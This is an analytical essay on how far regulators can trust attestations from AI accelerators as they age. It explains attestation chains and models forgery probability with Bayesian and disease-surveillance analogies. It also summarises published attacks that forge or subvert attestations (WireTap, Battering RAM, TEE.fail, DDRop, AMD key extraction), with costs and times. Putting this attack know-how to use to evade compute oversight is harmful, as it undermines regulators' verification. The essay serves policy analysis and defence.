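# How Far to Trust Attestations from AI Chips as They Age

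## How an AI chip proves what it is, and how that proof can be forged

An attestation is a signed statement that a computer chip produces, stating which chip it is, what firmware it runs (the low-level software that controls the hardware) and how its owner has configured it. The chip signs with a secret key that its manufacturer has certified, so someone can check the statement remotely. Cloud companies offer attestation to customers who want assurance that a rented server will keep their data private. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed using it to let governments check that companies and other governments follow rules on training large AI models.

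Suppose a regulator requires every AI accelerator in a data centre to run approved firmware that logs what the chip trains. The regulator's server requests an attestation from each of the data centre's 10,000 accelerators, all the same model, and receives 10,000 valid ones. An honest operator would produce this result, but so would one who runs 2,000 of the chips without logging and has found a way to forge their attestations. The operator owns the chips, the building and the network between the chips and the regulator. Shavit treats such a party as a "covert adversary", one that will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply. The regulator therefore needs to estimate how likely it is that this operator could have forged the attestations.

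People have proposed several uses for attestation besides logging. Verifying a chip's location has advanced furthest politically. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give the government a year to require safeguards that reveal illegal diversion of exported AI chips, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The options include inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips. For verifying workloads, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes certificates, signed by the chip, which confirm that a given model came from given code and data. For counting chips, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses a registry that follows each chip from factory to destruction. Attestations could help match chips to their entries, but they cover only the chips that an operator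 presents, so they cannot rule out undeclared chips elsewhere.

### One attestation, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, provides the standard vocabulary. The attester is the device that produces the evidence. A verifier checks the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the device can measure and sign faithfully. A reference value provider, also usually the manufacturer, supplies the known-good values for comparison. The regulator in the example is both verifier and relying party, and the word "appraiser" covers both roles.

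NVIDIA publishes few specifications for its version of the process. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed much of it by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100, a data-centre GPU. The account below follows theirs.

At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into fuses on each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Each time the GPU starts, it authenticates its firmware, then combines the fused secret with measurements of that firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The GPU signs its statements with the attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which ties it to one physical chip.

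Before relying on any statement, the appraiser checks a chain of five certificates. The chain runs from the attestation key's certificate to the device's certificate, then through two intermediate certificates to NVIDIA's root. The appraiser replaces the root it receives with its own stored copy, because a doctored driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

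The appraiser then requests the attestation and includes a random number, called a nonce, in the request. The GPU returns a signed report that contains the nonce and 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the driver and firmware versions. The appraiser uses these versions to fetch NVIDIA's reference values, checks the signature on them and compares them with the measurements. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

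NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists what a verifier reports, adds some finer checks, such as that secure boot is on and that the chip's debugging facilities are off. It has no entry for the chip's location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes the same gap in NVIDIA's scheme in general, so a rule about location needs another mechanism.

Many appraisers will not run these checks themselves. Intel's documentation (2026) describes a service that forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA for verification. It accepts up to eight GPUs per request, so the regulator would need at least 1,250 requests to cover the data centre. Intel also offers a local verifier, but it still gets its reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. This means one company makes the chip, certifies its key, defines what counts as good firmware, decides when to revoke a certificate,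 and often appraises the evidence too.

### The CPU's separate key

*Confidential computing* refers to hardware features that shield running code and data from the machine's own operator. On NVIDIA's GPUs, it works only together with a similar feature on the server's CPU. The CPU runs a protected virtual machine, which holds the code and data before they reach the GPU and has the privileges needed to configure the GPU. Intel's documentation therefore recommends a composite attestation, in which one verifier checks the CPU and another checks the GPU.

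The CPU signs with its own key, under a different manufacturer's certificate chain. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an AMD server processor derives this key from secrets fused into its silicon and from its firmware version. Each chip therefore has a different key, which changes when its firmware version changes. AMD's root key signs the processor family's certificate, and the family's key signs the chip's certificate.

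The second key adds a check but also another point of failure. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the protected virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. This matters most to the regulator when a rule concerns workloads. A GPU attestation may correctly show that a genuine H100 has approved firmware, but the claim about which model it trained depends on software running on the CPU. If the operator controls the CPU's environment, the GPU's signature does little to support that claim.

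### Fresh attestations and secret keys

The nonce provides *freshness*, which is proof that the chip made the statement just now. Without it, the operator could record 10,000 honest attestations on one day, change the firmware overnight and replay the recordings whenever the regulator asked. Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to prevent this: signed timestamps, nonces, and identifiers that a central distributor sends to both sides at intervals. Nonces suit chips that have no trustworthy clock, because an appraiser that receives its own unpredictable number back under a valid signature knows that the signing happened after it chose the number.

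A signed nonce shows the regulator that the signature is recent, but little more. The measured values may be older than the signature, since a device can store a measurement and sign it later, and the device's state can change a moment after signing. More seriously for the regulator, a nonce does not show who holds the key. Someone who has copied an attestation key can sign a new nonce as easily as the chip can, and the result will pass every freshness check.

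The certificate's expiry date does not help either. In a sample result that Intel publishes, the certificate chain for the GPU's attestation expires on 31 December 9999, while the certificates on the reference values expire in late 2027. The first date is presumably so distant because NVIDIA cannot replace the key once it has fused it into the chip. It does not indicate how long the key will stay secret. That leaves the revocation check. NVIDIA's verifier also requires a fresh response to this check, with its own nonce, but a "good" response means only that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificate. The certificate for a stolen key will still be reported as "good" if nobody has noticed the theft or NVIDIA has not yet acted on it.

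Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a choice one party makes about a system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system. Freshness checks show the appraiser that a statement is recent. Whether the key behind it still deserves trust is a separate judgement that should change as the chip ages.

### Routes to a false attestation

Manufacturers designed these features mainly for customers who distrust the software on a rented server, but a regulator faces a harder opponent. NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, covers an operator who reflashes firmware or pulls a GPU from its slot. It doesn't cover one who opens the chip package to probe the wiring, which would be difficult and could destroy the silicon. Intel (2025) also excludes physical attacks on the link between processor and memory. Research designs can have the same limits. *PAL*M* (2026),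 which would let a chip attest to properties of an AI model, assumes that the GPU hardware is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks and the swapping of GPUs. Shavit instead assumes, as many hardware security specialists do, that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can eventually defeat its attestation.

There are five main ways in which an operator might get a false statement past the appraiser.

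**Extracting a key.** An attacker who obtains a chip's attestation key, or the secret from which the chip derives it, can sign any measurements the appraiser would accept. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this the main security issue for location checks, because other chips could then be passed off as the real one. An attacker may be able to steal the key without access to the chip, since some manufacturers generate keys outside the device and copy them in. Birkholz and colleagues point out that such a key must exist unencrypted at some point in that process.

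An attacker can forge an attestation without learning the signing key by corrupting what the chip measures. The signature is genuine, but either the chip measures approved firmware while other code runs, or the code that takes the measurements is itself compromised.

An operator can **relay a genuine chip's answer** by forwarding the appraiser's challenge to an honest chip elsewhere and passing the reply back. Nobody has stolen a key, so there is nothing to revoke. Partly for this reason, Birkholz and colleagues require that evidence be tied securely to the environment it describes. That tie can fail in practice. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

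**Abusing the vendor's signing power.** The chipmaker signs certificates, firmware and reference values. A thief with the right signing key, a government that can compel the company, or a willing company could approve firmware that skips the logging, and every check would still pass. Shavit raises the possibility of collusion between chipmaker and operator, particularly where the operator is a powerful state. An attacker can sometimes get code accepted as vendor-signed without the vendor's key. According to a timeline on the site Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD processors used a weak hash function to check signatures on microcode (the lowest layer of a processor's updatable code), which allowed malicious microcode to load.

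An attacker who broke the mathematics behind the signature scheme could forge signatures without touching a chip. Ansari notes that cryptography built into hardware is hard to change, so replacing a deprecated algorithm may require new chips.

### Single-device breaks and class breaks

For a regulator assessing 10,000 statements, the most important property of an attack is how many chips it affects. A *single-device break* lets an attacker forge attestations for one chip or server at a time, while a *class break* lets them do so for every chip of a type at once.

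Physically extracting one chip's key compromises only that chip's identity. To hide 2,000 accelerators, the operator would have to repeat the work 2,000 times or reuse a few stolen identities. An appraiser can easily detect reuse by comparing the unique identifiers in the statements, but can easily miss it if it checks only that each statement chains to the manufacturer. Birkholz and colleagues warn against relying only on such a manufacturer-wide policy to determine which devices a party has authorised. In principle, relaying must also be done device by device, since each claimed identity needs a genuine chip somewhere to produce its statements.

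A broken signature scheme or a stolen vendor key, by contrast, affects every chip of that type. So does a flaw in the read-only startup code, because all chips of the same model carry the same code and nobody can change it after manufacture. Repair might mean replacing the chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion, or $30,000 each.

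Some attacks fall between a single-device break and a class break. *AMD SEV-SNP* reports that researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives its attestation keys. Each chip has its own secret, so this is formally a single-device break. But an operator who can run software on one server can run it on all of them, and across a fleet the result would be close to a class break. It is therefore more useful to ask how much work it takes to forge attestations for each additional chip.

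This is why 10,000 valid attestations from one chip type are not 10,000 independent pieces of evidence. Let *c* be the probability that the operator has a class break. Let *s* be the probability that, without one, it could forge the attestation of any given chip, and assume for the moment that success on one chip is independent of success on another. The probability that it could forge for *n* chips is then

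*c* + (1 − *c*) × *sⁿ*

The term with *s* shrinks quickly as *n* grows, but *c* does not shrink. The table uses invented values of 2% for *c* and 10% for *s*. Its last column shows the result of mistakenly treating every attestation as an independent test and multiplying the one-chip probability by itself.

| Chips the operator must forge for | Probability of success | If every attestation were independent |
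|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 2.0% | about 1 in 2 billion |
| 2,000 | 2.0% | effectively zero |

Attestations after the third chip add almost no evidence. An honest operator always passes and a dishonest one passes at least 2% of the time, so on these numbers the evidence can favour honesty by at most 50 to 1, however many chips attest. If *c* were 10%, the limit would be 10 to 1.

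If anything, the formula overstates the assurance a regulator gets, because the same staff would attack every chip with the same tools, and a team that has succeeded on 500 accelerators will probably succeed on the next. A larger fleet does mean more work for the operator. If a single-device break took one day of skilled work per chip, hiding 2,000 chips would take 2,000 working days, and that much activity may be hard to conceal. A class break avoids this per-chip work. Its probability limits what the regulator can conclude, and attestations cannot help estimate that probability because they look the same whether or not the break exists.

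## Estimating the chance of a hidden break

The *forgery probability*, *f*, is the probability that a party with something to hide could produce an attestation that passes. For a fleet of thousands of chips, *f* is close to the probability of a class break. A regulator who knew *f* could work out how much a valid attestation should change its view of an operator. Estimating *f* is harder, because the estimate has to rest on evidence other than the attestations.

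### How far a valid attestation moves the odds

Suppose the regulator believes, before any attestation arrives, that there is a 10% chance that the operator is breaking the logging rule. The odds of compliance are then 9 to 1. A compliant operator's chips will pass. A violator's chips will pass only if the operator can forge, which has probability *f*. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives, multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

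odds of compliance afterwards = odds beforehand × 1/*f*

If *f* is 1%, the odds against a violation rise from 9:1 to 900:1, leaving about a 0.1% chance of one. If *f* is 31%, the odds rise only to 29:1, leaving about a 3.3% chance.

The factor 1/*f* is an upper limit on how strongly a valid attestation counts as evidence of honesty, for two reasons. Honest chips sometimes fail a check, for example because someone installed a driver before the manufacturer published its reference values, so a pass is slightly less typical of honest operators. Some violators also pass without forging anything, by doing their forbidden work on chips they never declared.

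DNA evidence has the same limit, though some experts at first testified that false positives were impossible. *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* (Thompson, Taroni and Aitken, 2003) argues that even a small chance of a false positive can greatly reduce what a match proves. Suppose an unrelated person would match by coincidence one time in a billion, but the laboratory reports a false match one time in a hundred. A reported match then multiplies the odds that the suspect is the source by about 100 rather than a billion. The strength of a chip's signature scheme is like the one-in-a-billion figure, because it keeps anyone from guessing the key but matters little if someone can steal it.

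If the operator is like Shavit's covert adversary, which complies when it cannot forge an attestation, the regulator's 10% should be the chance that the operator would cheat if it could get away with it. The chance that it is cheating behind a valid attestation is then 10% × 31%, or 3.1%, almost the same as before. But here the attestation has deterred most violations instead of exposing them, so the regulator should not expect to see failed checks even if the scheme is working well.

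### Counting silent years

The regulator can observe two things that are relevant to *f*, the chip's age and *silence* (the absence of any public report of a break). No published method turns these into a forgery probability for attestation keys. The model below is an illustration, and its rates are assumptions.

The *break rate*, λ, is the yearly rate at which a given adversary gains the ability to forge attestations. Laboratory attacks and expert ratings of attackers can inform estimates of it. The *disclosure rate*, δ, is the yearly rate at which an existing secret break becomes public. Records of how long hidden weaknesses have lasted can inform estimates of this rate. The example uses λ = 0.10, which means an average wait of ten years for a break, and δ = 0.145, which means a break stays secret for about seven years on average.

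Of 100 chip types facing these rates, about 61 would have no break after five years, 27 would have a secret one and 12 would have one that has become public. The regulator knows that its own chip is not among the 12, so *f* is 27 out of the remaining 88, or 31%. If it ignored the fact that no break in its chip has become public, it would count all 39 broken types out of 100 and get 39%.

The general formula follows from the same bookkeeping. Let *N* be the share of types with no break and *S* the share with a secret one. New breaks move types from *N* to *S* at the rate λ*N*, and disclosures remove types from *S* at the rate δ*S*. The odds of a secret break, given silence, are *S*/*N*. New breaks add λ to these odds each year. The odds also grow at the rate λ, because *N* is shrinking, and fall at the rate δ, because secret breaks are surfacing. Together:

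yearly change in odds = λ + (λ − δ) × odds

This works like a savings account with a yearly deposit of λ and an interest rate of λ − δ, which is negative when breaks surface faster than they occur. If the odds are zero when the chip goes on sale, then after *t* years they are

odds = λ(e^((λ−δ)t) − 1) / (λ − δ)

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability:

*f* = λ(e^((λ−δ)t) − 1) / (λe^((λ−δ)t) − δ)

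In the example, the odds are 0.448, so *f* = 0.448/1.448, or about 31%. When the two rates are equal, the odds are λ*t*, and *f* = λ*t*/(1 + λ*t*).

The table keeps λ at 0.10 and varies only the disclosure rate.

| Disclosure rate δ | Average time a break stays secret | *f* after 5 silent years | *f* in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | forever | 39% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 36% | 100% |
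| 0.145 | about 7 years | 31% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 18% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 year | 10% | 10% |

In the long run, *f* settles at λ/δ if λ is smaller than δ, and rises to 100% otherwise. So the absence of a known break puts a lasting limit on doubt only if breaks surface faster than they occur. Even then, *f* may level off too late for the limit to help. With δ at 0.145, *f* is 57% after 20 years and still rising, and few operators will run the same chips for that long.

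In this model, silence only slows the regulator's loss of confidence after the chip goes on sale, unless the starting doubt is above λ/δ, as it might be if a chip reached the market with a suspected flaw. In that case, silence can raise confidence.

### The precedent in disease surveillance

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when deciding whether a country is free of a disease that nobody has detected there. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (2024) describes the task as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". Most polio infections, for example, cause no symptoms, and the virus can spread for a long time before it paralyses anyone.

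Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, estimated the probability that Australia was free of wild poliovirus. They started at 50% and updated the estimate for each month without a detection, allowing for a chance of about 0.28% a month that a traveller had reintroduced the virus, based on one imported case in 30 years. If one person in 100,000 were infected, surveillance would have an 8.2% chance of detecting the virus each month, and five years without a detection would raise the probability to 96.9%. If one in a million were infected, the monthly chance would be 0.9%, and the same five years would raise the probability to 56.5%.

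Their method is a monthly version of the silence formula. The long-run chance of hidden infection is the chance of introduction divided by the chance of detection, just as *f* settles at λ/δ. For the more common infection, 0.28% divided by 8.2% is 3.4%, close to the 3.1% that remained after five years. Further silence after that point would barely change the estimate.

*Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh et al., 2026) applied a similar method to past data from Nigeria. After 23 months without a detection, the method gave an 85% probability that the country was free of wild poliovirus, but the virus reappeared in Borno state in July 2016. The estimate was still reasonable, since an outcome with a 15% chance happens about one time in seven. By 2020, when officials certified that transmission had stopped, the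 method gave 98%.

The comparison with chips is weaker in two respects. First, health officials can calculate a detection rate from steps they can measure. Nightingale and colleagues multiply the chance that an infected person becomes paralysed (0.5%) by the chances that a doctor reports the case, that staff collect good samples and that the laboratory finds the virus (97%). A regulator has no such direct measurements of the steps by which another party's secret break would come to light. Second, unlike a virus, an operator with a forgery has every reason to avoid detection.

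### What the silence formula assumes

The formula treats both rates as constant, but λ probably rises as researchers publish related attacks and used chips become cheap enough to experiment on. This has little effect on *f* if the average λ is right. If λ were 0.05 for the first two and a half years and 0.15 for the next two and a half, *f* would be 33% instead of 31%. An error in the average would change *f* more.

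It also assumes the same disclosure rate for every break. Nightingale and colleagues found that the sensitivity of polio surveillance varied widely between districts, and disclosure rates may vary similarly between breaks. Suppose half of all breaks surface at a rate of 0.29 a year and half never surface, which keeps the average at 0.145. After five years, *f* is 33%, almost the same as with a single rate. But in the long run *f* climbs towards 100% instead of levelling off at 69%, because the breaks still undisclosed are increasingly those that nobody will ever report. Using an average disclosure rate is therefore safer for a young chip than for an old one.

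The formula covers one adversary. An operator that can buy a break, or receive one from an allied government, has a higher λ than its own staff would achieve. But the formula overestimates *f* because it treats every break as usable. Forging a statement for one server in a laboratory is much easier than hiding 2,000 accelerators, and a firmware update can close a weakness that nobody outside has reported.

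The last assumption is that public research is independent of the adversary's success. Researchers may publish weaknesses at the same pace whether or not the adversary has already found one. If so, a lack of published weaknesses is equally likely in both cases and is not evidence of either. δ should include only the extra publicity that a secret break causes, such as a leak or the discovery of a forged statement. Records of hidden weaknesses may overstate δ, because they include weaknesses that outsiders would have found anyway. If they do, the true value of *f* in the example lies between 31% and 39%.

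Dependence could also work in the regulator's favour. A chip that has resisted every published attack may be hard to break, so the absence of a published break is also a reason to lower λ. Nobody can tell from that absence alone which effect is larger.

### Why a clean record adds nothing

An operator whose chips have attested every day for five years will have 1,825 valid results, but together they are no stronger evidence of compliance than the first one alone. The first valid attestation multiplied the odds of compliance by 1/*f*. The second would raise them further only if a forgery that passed on Monday might fail on Tuesday. If the forgery works, it passes on both days, and so do honest chips. The second result is therefore equally likely whether or not the operator is complying, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

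Salako and Zhao (2022) studied an equivalent problem in software testing, where test results may depend on each other, in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. A system that fails slightly more than one time in 10,000 would be too unreliable for some nuclear safety equipment. If the first result settles all the others, this system has an almost 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether it takes ten tests or ten million, so more tests add no confidence.

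A record would be useful if forgeries sometimes contained mistakes that the appraiser would notice. If each forged statement had an independent 1% chance of such a mistake, 300 statements would expose the forger with a probability of 95%. But an operator can often test each forgery before sending it, for instance with Intel's local verifier, so the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that the standard checks cannot catch.

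Daily attestation is still useful because each new statement extends the claim to another day. An operator that was honest in its first year and cannot forge attestations would fail a check if it started running unapproved firmware in its second. But a longer record of passed checks does not lower the chance that the attestations are forged, because successful forgeries would pass the same checks. Years without a public report of a break, by contrast, are weak evidence that no secret break exists, since a secret break has some chance of becoming public each year.

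### Conservative Bayesian inference

A regulator that uses the silence formula has to choose either a value for λ or a *prior*, a set of probabilities over its possible values fixed before the evidence arrives. Safety engineers have the same difficulty when they must show that a system almost never fails and have seen few failures or none. If they choose a prior for its mathematical convenience, they may build in beliefs they have no grounds for, and with so little data those beliefs can decide the answer.

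They avoid this problem with *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate meets the design goal". Many priors fit such a partial statement, so the assessor finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion given the test results, and reports that conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved a theorem of this kind for self-driving cars. Let ε be the design goal for the probability of a fatal accident per mile, and let θ be the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the car meets it. Let *p* be the less demanding rate that the assessor wants to claim. After *n* miles without a fatality, the lowest confidence that the assessor can have in *p* is

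θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The worst prior puts all its probability on two rates. It puts probability θ exactly at the goal ε, the highest rate that still meets it, and the rest just above *p*, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its cars are as safe as human drivers, who have about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Its design goal is 100 times safer, and it is already 90% confident that the cars meet that goal. Going from 90% to 95% confidence means raising the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a fatality. A widely cited RAND Corporation study, which used classical statistics and no prior, put the figure at 275 million. If the company were only 10% confident at the start, it would need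 476 million miles under the theorem. No amount of driving would support a claim better than the design goal, because the company has stated no belief about rates below it.

A prior that looks neutral can be far less cautious than a worst-case analysis. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates how many tests a program must pass before an assessor can be 99% sure it will handle its next 46 tasks. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, the answer is 4,602 tests. It rises to as many as 46,861 when the assessor keeps only a few of that prior's probabilities and assumes the worst case for the rest.

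### Does the method transfer to attestations?

Accepted attestations can't be counted like miles driven without an accident because, unlike an accident, an accepted forgery can go unnoticed. Suppose *v* is the chance that anyone would notice a forged statement after the appraiser had accepted it. An extension of the theorem replaces ε and *p* in the formula with *v*ε and *vp*. If *v* is 1, the formula is unchanged. If *v* is 1%, the assessor needs about 100 times as many trials to reach the same confidence. If *v* is zero, the number of trials has no effect, so an assessor who began 90% confident remains 90% confident.

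*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) proves that if an assessor has some doubt about whether test results are independent, confidence in the software rises at first as successful tests accumulate but eventually falls towards zero. A long run of successes increasingly fits explanations other than reliable software, such as tests that were too easy or a checking procedure that misses failures.

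If the system might be perfect, as simple safety software might be, passing tests never lowers confidence in it. But suppose the assessor is 70% confident that the system is perfect and assigns the remaining 30% to the possibility that its results all go the same way. Confidence stays at 70% however many tests the system passes. A regulator is in this position if it is 70% confident that an operator has no forgery and accepts that any forgery would pass every time. Salako and Zhao conclude that an assessor needs other evidence to rule out the pessimistic explanations.

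Incomplete records cause a related problem even when failures are visible. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should intervene, and that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. In one scenario, an assessor who knew which kind of failure had occurred lost all confidence after a single failure, and no finite run of successes could restore it. An assessor with the same prior beliefs, who knew only that some failure had occurred, could regain confidence after enough successes. Having less information made the second assessor more optimistic, although both used worst-case methods. The study leaves aside the possibility that the record of what counts as a failure is wrong, which is the main worry for an attestation log.

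The worst-case search transfers much better when the observation is that nobody has published a break, because the regulator can check this. Suppose experts will say only that they are 80% confident an adversary's break rate λ is at most 0.10. For beliefs of this form, the 2025 result by Salako and Muhammad means that the search need consider only one value of λ up to 0.10 and one above it. With δ at 0.145 and five years without a published break, the worst prior puts 80% probability on λ = 0.10 and 20% on λ of about 0.85, which describes an adversary that typically succeeds in a little over a year. A much faster adversary would give a slightly lower *f*, because its break would have had longer to surface. The worst prior gives an *f* of 40%, compared with 31% when λ is known to be 0.10.

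If the regulator also assumes nothing about disclosure, the worst value of δ is zero, and *f* rises to 51%. If the chance of violation starts at 10%, the three values of *f* reduce it to 3.3%, 4.3% and 5.4%.

Each of these worst cases applies only to the claim it was found for. Zhao and colleagues warn that the most cautious prior for one claim can be too optimistic for another. A regulator that wants to know whether the keys will stay secure for five more years has to search again for the worst-case prior.

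### Are these numbers only guesses?

The whole calculation rests on guesses. Nobody has a count of secret class breaks, so no data can confirm a λ of 0.10, and writing *f* as 31% implies too much precision. Polio modelling shows the danger of relying on such estimates. Nightingale and colleagues describe an earlier model of polio in Nigeria, which used data up to March 2015. It put the probability of elimination at 84% and predicted that, if the virus were still circulating, someone would almost certainly detect a case by the end of 2015. The virus was still circulating, but no one detected it until July 2016.

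A regulator that never states a guess for *f* is still making one. If it accepts every valid attestation as proof, it is acting as though *f* were close to zero, and if it ignores attestations altogether, it is acting as though *f* were close to one. Writing a number down lets other people challenge it. Salako and Muhammad make a similar point in their 2026 paper about formal methods for collecting expert judgement. These methods are meant to make a judgement transparent and repeatable, not to uncover an existing true probability. Analysts used them in a major assessment of nuclear risk in the United States for quantities on which they had too little experimental evidence.

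Many decisions also don't need an exact value of *f*. Suppose the regulator will rely on attestations alone if the chance of a violation is below 5%, and will send inspectors otherwise. If that chance starts at 10%, the threshold falls where *f* is 47%, so the regulator only needs to judge whether *f* is above or below that. It would rely on attestations alone at either the estimate of 31% or the worst case of 40%, but would send inspectors at the 51% that results from treating the lack of reported breaks as no evidence. The decision therefore depends on whether secret breaks tend to surface, and evidence about δ is more useful to the regulator than a better estimate of λ.

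Some data centres can be ranked for inspection without estimating the rates. In the silence formula, *f* always rises with the chip's age and with λ, and falls as δ rises. So if two data centres use chips that face the same adversary and attract the same public scrutiny, the one with the older chips should be inspected first.

This defence works only if someone can justify at least one limit. Salako and Muhammad (2025) treat the worst case as a choice between accepting and rejecting a system, and point out that the method can be only as conservative as the assessor's beliefs allow. An assessor with no grounds for limiting λ must assume an adversary may have broken the chip soon after its release. The worst case for *f* is then 100%, and a valid attestation does not change the odds.

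## What laboratory attacks show about cost and time

Regulators cannot observe how often operators secretly learn to forge attestations. The most direct public evidence about the break rate, λ, comes from attacks that researchers publish. Anyone can count these attacks, and they show roughly what a forgery costs, how long it takes and whether the manufacturer repairs the flaw. But they come from academics with one server in a lab, while the regulator in the example faces an operator with at least 1,250 servers.

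### Four attacks on server memory

A CPU that supports confidential computing encrypts a protected program's data before storing it in memory, which sits on removable modules outside the processor. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects a single program, while Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine. All three leave the wires between the processor and the memory modules exposed. An attacker can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot to watch or disturb the traffic.

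Researchers disclosed four attacks of this kind in 2025 and 2026. Each age in the table is the time from the processor's launch to the attack's disclosure.

| Attack | Disclosed | Target and its age | Equipment | Access and time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX, 4.5 years | under $1,000 | under 45 minutes | Attestation signing key |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, 4.5 years | about $50 | brief access to the motherboard | AMD processor vouched for a tampered virtual machine |
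| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, 1.4 to 2.8 years | under $1,000 | about 15 minutes | Attestation signing key from a fully updated server |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel TDX, 3.7 years | $159 | one visit, minutes to install | Startup measurement altered |

*WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) credits WireTap to researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue. They used the stolen key to forge statements that Intel's verification software accepted, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. They used one forged statement to join the test version of a blockchain that relies on SGX, and received a secret that only trusted machines should hold.

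KU Leuven, a Belgian university with researchers on the team behind Battering RAM, puts the attack's cost below 50 euros. Keysight (2025) explains that on AMD servers, the processor accepted an old record of a legitimate virtual machine while a different one was starting, then signed a statement that the new one was genuine. The team therefore did not need to steal a key.

Both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, from the Georgia Tech and Purdue team, extended the method to DDR5, which current servers use. Chuang and colleagues took a key from an Intel server that the company rated as fully up to date, and could then sign false statements for any processor. One of their forgeries contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust rating. The Ritual engineer estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes, while Schneier on Security's *New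 Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a news report that gives three minutes. On AMD's newest processors, the team extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation key.

DDRop makes the processor accept incorrect memory contents as genuine. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, started their own virtual machine and replaced its startup measurement with that of a trusted one, and Intel's firmware then signed the false value. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the team could read another customer's memory only in TDX's default mode. Replacing the measurement also works in the stricter mode. This matters to a regulator because an operator hiding its own work needs only to replace the measurement.

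### What the prices mean for a fleet

Each of these attacks breaks a single device, so the operator has to repeat it. Suppose the operator wants false CPU statements from the 250 servers that hold its 2,000 hidden accelerators. At $159 a server, DDRop boards would cost about $40,000, not much more than one H100. A team using TEE.fail could reuse its equipment and, at 15 minutes a server, would need about 63 hours. If the appraiser never compares device identities, one stolen key would be enough for all 250 servers.

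The $159 that De Meulemeester and colleagues report covers parts but not development or assembly labour. But they have published the board designs and firmware, and the TEE.fail team has released its schematics, so the next attacker can skip most of that work. Both attacks also require control of the server's software, which the operator already has.

Cost estimates have fallen sharply, partly because earlier ones were too high. Chuang and colleagues cite a figure of about $170,000 for earlier equipment, which they attribute to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020). That attack revealed only which memory addresses a program used. Chuang and colleagues consider the figure a large overestimate, since they obtained much more for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. A regulator should therefore treat a published cost as an upper limit,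 because it is what one team happened to spend.

Repairs can also raise the cost of an attack only slightly. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) defeated SEV-SNP attestation with about $10 of equipment and one-time access to a memory module. AMD published a bulletin in December 2024, and the manufacturers now check for the trick when a server starts. According to SecurityWeek, researchers told Intel and AMD about Battering RAM in February 2025, two months after the bulletin. The repair had raised the cost of an attack from about $10 to about $50.

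### Attacks that use only software

Some recent attacks on AMD processors need no contact with the hardware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret of AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors, which had been on sale for about five years. Anyone with that secret can sign as any firmware version, including unreleased ones.

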